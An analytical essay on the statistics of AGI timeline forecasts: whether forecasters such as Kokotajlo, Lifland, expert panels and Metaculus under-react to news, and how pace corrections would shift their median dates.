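Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus. It also found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and avoided large, rapid changes. So it would be no surprise if AI forecasters under-reacted to news too.

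A pattern in past revisions may still be a poor guide to future ones. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (Frydman and Stillwagon, 2021) studied a related regression, of individual inflation forecasters' errors on their revisions, and found that its coefficients were unstable over time.

### Why a run of revisions can mislead

Few AI forecasters have revised an AGI date more than about a dozen times. If successive revisions are independent, a correlation between them estimated from ten pairs has a standard error of about 0.32, so it would have to exceed roughly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling the revisions for several events when each has only a few. AGI is a single event, and pooling several people's forecasts of it adds less information because they all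 react to the same new models.

A run of updates in one direction can also be rational. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that an efficient forecast only has to equal the average of the probabilities it might later change to. Most updates can therefore go one way, as long as the rarer updates in the other direction are large enough to balance them. This pattern is typical of questions about whether something will happen by a certain date.

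The example forecast behaves like this if the only news each year is that AGI hasn't arrived. After t years, the new median is the time T at which F(T) = (1 + F(t)) ÷ 2, where F(x) is the probability the original forecast gave to AGI arriving within x years.

| Years without AGI | Chance of AGI by December 2031 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | December 2036 |
| 1 | 23.6% | January 2037 |
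| 2 | 20.1% | August 2037 |
| 3 | 14.7% | June 2038 |
| 4 | 7.8% | June 2039 |
| 5 | 0% | July 2040 |

The probability falls and the median moves later every year, even though the forecaster is calibrated and updates correctly on the evidence. These moves are balanced by the 24 percent chance that AGI arrives within the five years and the probability jumps to 100 percent. We don't see that jump in the history of AGI forecasts because AGI hasn't arrived. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* describes a model with another source of drift. The model treats each calendar year as a trial with an unknown chance of success, so each year without AGI also lowers the estimated chance for the next year.

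Repeated shifts to later medians are therefore weak evidence of bias, while repeated shifts to earlier ones are somewhat stronger evidence because they go against the drift toward later dates.

Efficient forecasts have an expected change of zero only on some scales. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* showed that this holds for probabilities but not for log-odds. If a 20 percent forecast is equally likely to become 10 or 30 percent, its expected change is zero, but its log-odds fall on average, from −1.39 to −1.52. The rule doesn't always hold for median dates either. It holds for mean dates, but a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive has no mean date. The cleanest test would track the probability of AGI by one fixed year, but few people publish that probability regularly.

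### Two forecasters since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the longest published forecast histories. The dates in the table come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), except for the last row, which subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

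| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both forecasters shortened their timelines again in August and November 2026. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. In August Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027.

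Kokotajlo's revisions seem to come in runs in the same direction. The project puts Kokotajlo's 2018 median at about 2070. From there it moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times, reversing direction only twice in ten opportunities. If each move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would occur about 5 percent of the time.

But several of those moves are doubtful. The project inferred the 2018 and early 2020 medians from the probability Kokotajlo gave for 2040. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. A later move, from the end of 2029 to "around 2030", appears only because the project treats a bare year as the middle of that year. Starting in August 2021 and dropping that move leaves two reversals in six opportunities, and two or fewer would occur by chance 34 percent of the time.

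Lifland's five moves from 2060 to 2031 are harder to dismiss as chance because they all went against the natural drift, but they had several causes. Lifland attributes the first move to underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, and part of the 2024 move to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Early versions of the group's own model and higher-than-expected RE-Bench scores then brought the date to 2032.

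The shifts to later dates in 2025 were much too large for drift alone to explain. Assuming a log standard deviation of 1, nine months without AGI would have moved Kokotajlo's April 2025 median back about four months, but it moved about 29 months, partly because the method changed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), introduced that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Lifland had already moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the old model and METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down.

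April's move in the other direction reflected both new developments and changes to the model. New systems had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and METR had revised its measure. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

Some of the August shift may also come from the project's clarification that month that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown, which could move a date without anyone changing their mind. If the example forecast assumed no slowdown, and the forecaster gave a 10 percent chance that governments would permanently stop AI development, the unconditional median would be 11.5 years instead of 10. The project didn't publish forecasts under both conditions, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the clarification.

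### Following the same people

A crowd's median forecast can change just because different people answer. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) reduces this problem by tracking repeated forecasts from 13 named people, as well as from FutureSearch itself and Metaculus. Most of these forecasts moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved later, and only Todd's moved earlier. All the forecasts revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

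That agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests, because they saw the same models and read one another's work. Kokotajlo's August 2025 revision, for example, followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who is also on the chart. The group's average can also move slowly even if each person reacts fully to news, because the news reaches people at different times. The chart includes only people with at least two forecasts, and someone whose view hasn't changed has less reason to publish a second. It also groups the forecasts into four dates and accepts varying definitions of AGI.

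The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives a better comparison, though not of AGI dates. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

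The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed. The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts in earlier records, so their new answers may already include some of the correction that those records imply.

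About 74 percent of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people made large moves up and 29 made large moves down, a split that chance alone would produce fairly often. The comparison can't test for under-reaction, because that requires at least two revisions per person, which would take a third survey.

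### Under-reaction or fresh news

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many of November's revisions were overdue. METR's report on Anthropic prompted them, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the pace of their internal development. The April update lends this view some support. In it, the forecasters noted that AI company researchers they respected expected automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did, but they gave those views little weight because many other researchers disagreed. That now looks like under-reaction, though it would have looked prudent if METR had found no acceleration. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have since overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

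The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against a steady reluctance to move forecasts earlier. In January 2026, someone who believed that Kokotajlo under-reacts would have seen his forecasts getting later and adjusted the median to beyond December 2030. By April, Kokotajlo had moved the median earlier, to about mid-2029.

But reversals don't prove that forecasters respond well to news, because random error in stated medians also produces them. If one answer happens to be a year too late, the next revision tends to undo it. With noise alone, successive revisions have a correlation of −0.5. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared their own views with Kokotajlo and Lifland's, revised the comparison after looking more closely at the numbers, and admitted that their own views weren't stable on reflection. Such noise could hide real under-reaction.

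Errors in forecasts made after the earlier misses were known are more direct evidence of the remaining bias. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, before the survey began, reached 3.1 hours, which is 89 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters were therefore partly wrong about what AI could already do. Cotra's January forecast also looked too low within weeks, and the project's August model had made November's research speed-up look very unlikely.

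All three misses suggest that forecasters were still somewhat biased towards expecting slow progress during 2026. But the misses all concern software work and AI research, where progress was unusually fast, and they came before the large revisions of November. A correction based on them would therefore fit the August forecasts better than the November ones. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will provide an early check on whether November's revisions went too far, unless a deliberate slowdown breaks the assumption behind it.

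## How far the corrections move AGI dates

The 2025 AI Digest survey gave an average pace multiplier of 1.20, with a 95 percent range from 0.88 to 1.64 if its errors were independent. Scaling a forecast divides the remaining wait by the multiplier, so the same correction moves a distant date by years and a near one by weeks. Four forecasts from 2026 include both near and distant dates.

### The forecasts to correct

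The most distant date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts' median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

With an 80 percent chance of that agreement, the experts' unconditional probabilities are about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. A lognormal distribution with a median wait of 31 years and a log standard deviation of 1 comes within a percentage point of all four. On this new calculation, the experts' unconditional median is about 2057, and their forecast is as wide as the example forecast. The fit is approximate because it multiplies medians from separate questions and treats the last 20 percent as arrivals after 2100,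 although some of it probably represents "never".

Patel (2026) reports that the median forecast of Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, for full automation is 2040. The figure appears in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo published on 27 November. Full automation may include physical work, which the panel's definition of AGI excludes.

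The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November is for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. AI able to automate all white-collar work is closer to what other forecasters mean by AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

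By late October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive on the Metaculus question whose definition includes robotic abilities. Their median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

### The corrected dates

The following dates are new calculations. Each wait runs from the date of the forecast, and a date given only as a year counts as the middle of that year. The results include months to show the size of each shift, but the forecasts are far less precise than that.

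| Milestone and forecaster | Median as forecast | Pace 0.88 | Pace 1.20 | Pace 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project | Mid-2027 (assumed) | August 2027 | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| General AI, Metaculus | November 2030 | May 2031 | March 2030 | April 2029 |
| Full automation, Erdil | 2040 | May 2042 | March 2038 | March 2035 |
| AGI, expert panel, if most agree before 2100 | 2050 | October 2053 | June 2046 | January 2041 |
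| AGI, expert panel, unconditional | About 2057 | 2061 | 2052 | 2045 |

The table uses mid-2027 for the superhuman AI researcher because "probably in 2027" doesn't specify a median. If the median were the end of 2027, the three corrected dates would be February 2028, October 2027 and July 2027.

For the panel, it is better to correct the unconditional median than the conditional one, because faster progress should raise the 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, and scaling the conditional median leaves that chance unchanged. On the fitted curve, a pace of 1.20 raises the chance of arrival by 2100 from 81 to 85 percent.

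Every corrected date assumes that the forecaster shares the average error of the AI Digest respondents, hasn't already corrected for it, and makes the same proportional error about the milestone as the respondents made about test scores and revenue. None of the four forecasts clearly meets all three conditions. Lifland and colleagues had just revised their dates in response to faster progress, so applying a pace of 1.20 to those dates would probably count some of the same evidence twice.

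The panel, however, may need a larger correction than the survey implies. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14 percent in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that benchmark results rose faster than most panelists expected in the near term. By contrast, the AI Digest respondents were close to right on most of their benchmarks.

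If the survey's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the range of multipliers widens to 0.74–1.96, and Erdil's corrected median could be anywhere from 2033 to 2045.

### Smaller than the disagreements

If progress is 1.20 times as fast as forecast, the Metaculus median moves eight months earlier, Erdil's a little over two years earlier and the panel's conditional median four years earlier. The Metaculus and panel medians are almost 20 years apart. Progress would have to be more than five times as fast as forecast to bring the panel's median forward from 2050 to the Metaculus date of November 2030, and 3.4 times as fast to bring Erdil's date forward to match. The largest such multiplier in the survey was 1.74, for Cybench, measured from the starting score respondents were given.

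Applying the same correction to every forecast can't settle the disagreement, because it shortens all the predicted waits by the same proportion. At a pace of 1.20, the panel and Metaculus would still be about 16 years apart.

Different definitions explain some of these gaps. Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system, and the median for that is September 2027, more than three years before the median for general AI. On a third question, with far fewer forecasters, the median time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives about January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, but it is still odd for superintelligence to come first. Each of these differences is larger than the eight-month correction.

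Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours compares groups that used the Metaculus definition. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2048, while Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave it about 28 percent by 2030 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains part of the gap. The Metaculus crowd has also changed its own forecast. Its median was 2033 in February 2026, so by late October it had shifted at least two years earlier, more than three times what the correction would add.

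Changing one assumption in a model can move its forecast more than the statistical correction does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, examines the AI Futures Project's earlier model. One of that model's 33 parameters sets whether AI's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note offers an eight-parameter model whose median date for automating 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032. Correcting the wait until then by a factor of 1.20 moves the date about a year earlier. The date moves to 2034 if software improvements become harder to find at close to the fastest rate the note considers.

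Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software without needing much more computing power or data. Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that this loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

That difference alone could account for most of the gap between their dates. Suppose the explosion would bring full automation, and the time to reach it by slower routes follows a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, set so that Erdil's overall median is 2040. Raising the chance of an explosion from 20 to 30 percent would then make Erdil's median three years earlier, in mid-2037. A 50 percent chance would put it at about the end of 2028. A pace multiplier of 1.20 moves the median by only 27 months. Past errors on benchmark scores don't show which probability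 of an explosion is right.

### How much of the error transfers

The table applies the whole of the survey's error to each date. The transfer fraction is the share of the near-term log error that we assume also applies to AGI:

log pace for AGI = transfer fraction × measured log pace

If the fraction is one half, a pace of 1.20 becomes √1.20, or about 1.10. The example forecast's median then falls from 10 years to 9.1, instead of 8.3. Erdil's median becomes April 2039, and the range for paces of 0.88 to 1.64 narrows to mid-2037 through mid-2041.

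The case for a high fraction is that people forecast next year's results and AGI from the same beliefs about growth in computing power, algorithms and investment. If a forecaster has the growth rate wrong, every date calculated from it will be wrong too. In March 2025 Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing while a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far, but Todd's figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 were too low. The survey's respondents underestimated revenue as well as test results. The fraction could exceed 1. The panel's spring 2026 forecast for METR's 80 percent time horizon implies doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight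 hours was 2030. Together these answers imply that growth will slow. If it doesn't, the panel's longer forecasts will prove worse than its shorter ones.

The case for a low fraction is that scores measure work with clear goals, while AGI also has to do work without them. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. The same limit applies to METR's study of Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the rise in the company's combined test score sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29, but most of the tests in it have clear goals and checkable results. Tadepalli argues that faster AI research is evidence about automating AI research, not about the later step to expert-level ability in every field. People with late AGI dates often expect that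 step to be slow, because AI would need data from fields where data is hard to collect. People with early dates can share this doubt. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in real jobs.

The right fraction also depends on whose forecast it is. A surprise on benchmarks should move Lifland's date further than Erdil's, because Lifland gives benchmarks more weight. Erdil could have predicted every 2025 benchmark score correctly and still have a median AGI date of 2040.

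Shrinkage allows for noise in the measured error, while the transfer fraction is the share of the error that applies to AGI. A forecaster may need both, as well as a discount for corrections already made. With a correlation of 0.3 between the survey's errors and a prior standard deviation of 0.3, shrinkage keeps 71 percent of the log error of 0.186. If half of that transfers to AGI and the forecaster has already corrected for half of the transferred error, 0.033 remains, and the ten-year median becomes 9.7 years, about four months earlier. Several moderate discounts can together remove most of a correction, as in this example, though the two halves are invented.

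### The chance of arrival within ten years

Median dates don't show the effect of widening, so the next table gives the probability of AGI arriving within ten years of each forecast. It shifts the forecasts by a pace of 1.20 and widens them by a factor of 1.35, the smallest factor consistent with the 2021 Metaculus count. The table uses the unconditional curve for the panel and a lognormal fitted to the median and upper quartile for Metaculus.

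| Correction | Example forecast | Expert panel, AGI | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13% | 75% |
| Shifted | 57% | 17% | 79% |
| Widened | 50% | 20% | 69% |
| Shifted and widened | 55% | 24% | 73% |
| Widened, with half the shift | 53% | 22% | 71% |

The panel's median is well beyond ten years, so widening moves some of its probability inside that period and raises the ten-year chance more than the shift does. The Metaculus median is only four years away, so widening moves some probability past ten years and more than cancels the shift's effect on the ten-year chance. The example forecast's median is exactly ten years away, so widening alone doesn't change its ten-year chance.

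For the panel, then, the chance of AGI by 2036 depends at least as much on whether the experts are overconfident as on whether they underestimate the pace of progress. The size of the shift is still uncertain. Without widening, a pace of 0.88 gives a ten-year chance of 10 percent for the panel and 45 percent for the example forecast, while a pace of 1.64 gives 26 and 69 percent.

The combined rows assume the two faults are separate. If forecasters missed on the 2021 questions partly because of a shared bias within each subject, the widening factor already covers some of what the shift corrects. The rows also assume all three forecasts are too narrow by the same factor. That is doubtful for Metaculus, whose middle half implies a log standard deviation of about 1.45, already wider than the example forecast is after widening.

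Uncertainty about the correction itself is another reason to widen a forecast, but a much weaker one. If it is independent of the forecast's other errors, the variances add:

new log standard deviation = √(forecast log standard deviation² + correction uncertainty²)

Suppose the log pace has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is larger than the survey's standard error of 0.12 to 0.23 to allow for doubt about how much of the correction transfers to AGI forecasts. The example forecast's log standard deviation then rises from 1 to √1.16, or about 1.08, and its 80 percent range widens from 2.8–36 years to 2.5–40 years.

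Published forecasts are often so wide that the added uncertainty hardly matters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's 80 percent range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, a log standard deviation of roughly 1.55. Combining this with an uncertainty of 0.4 raises it to 1.60. Kokotajlo's range, the narrowest of the three forecasters', ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and its log standard deviation rises from 0.85 to 0.94. Even these increases may be too large, because forecasters who give such wide ranges have presumably already allowed for being wrong about the pace of progress.
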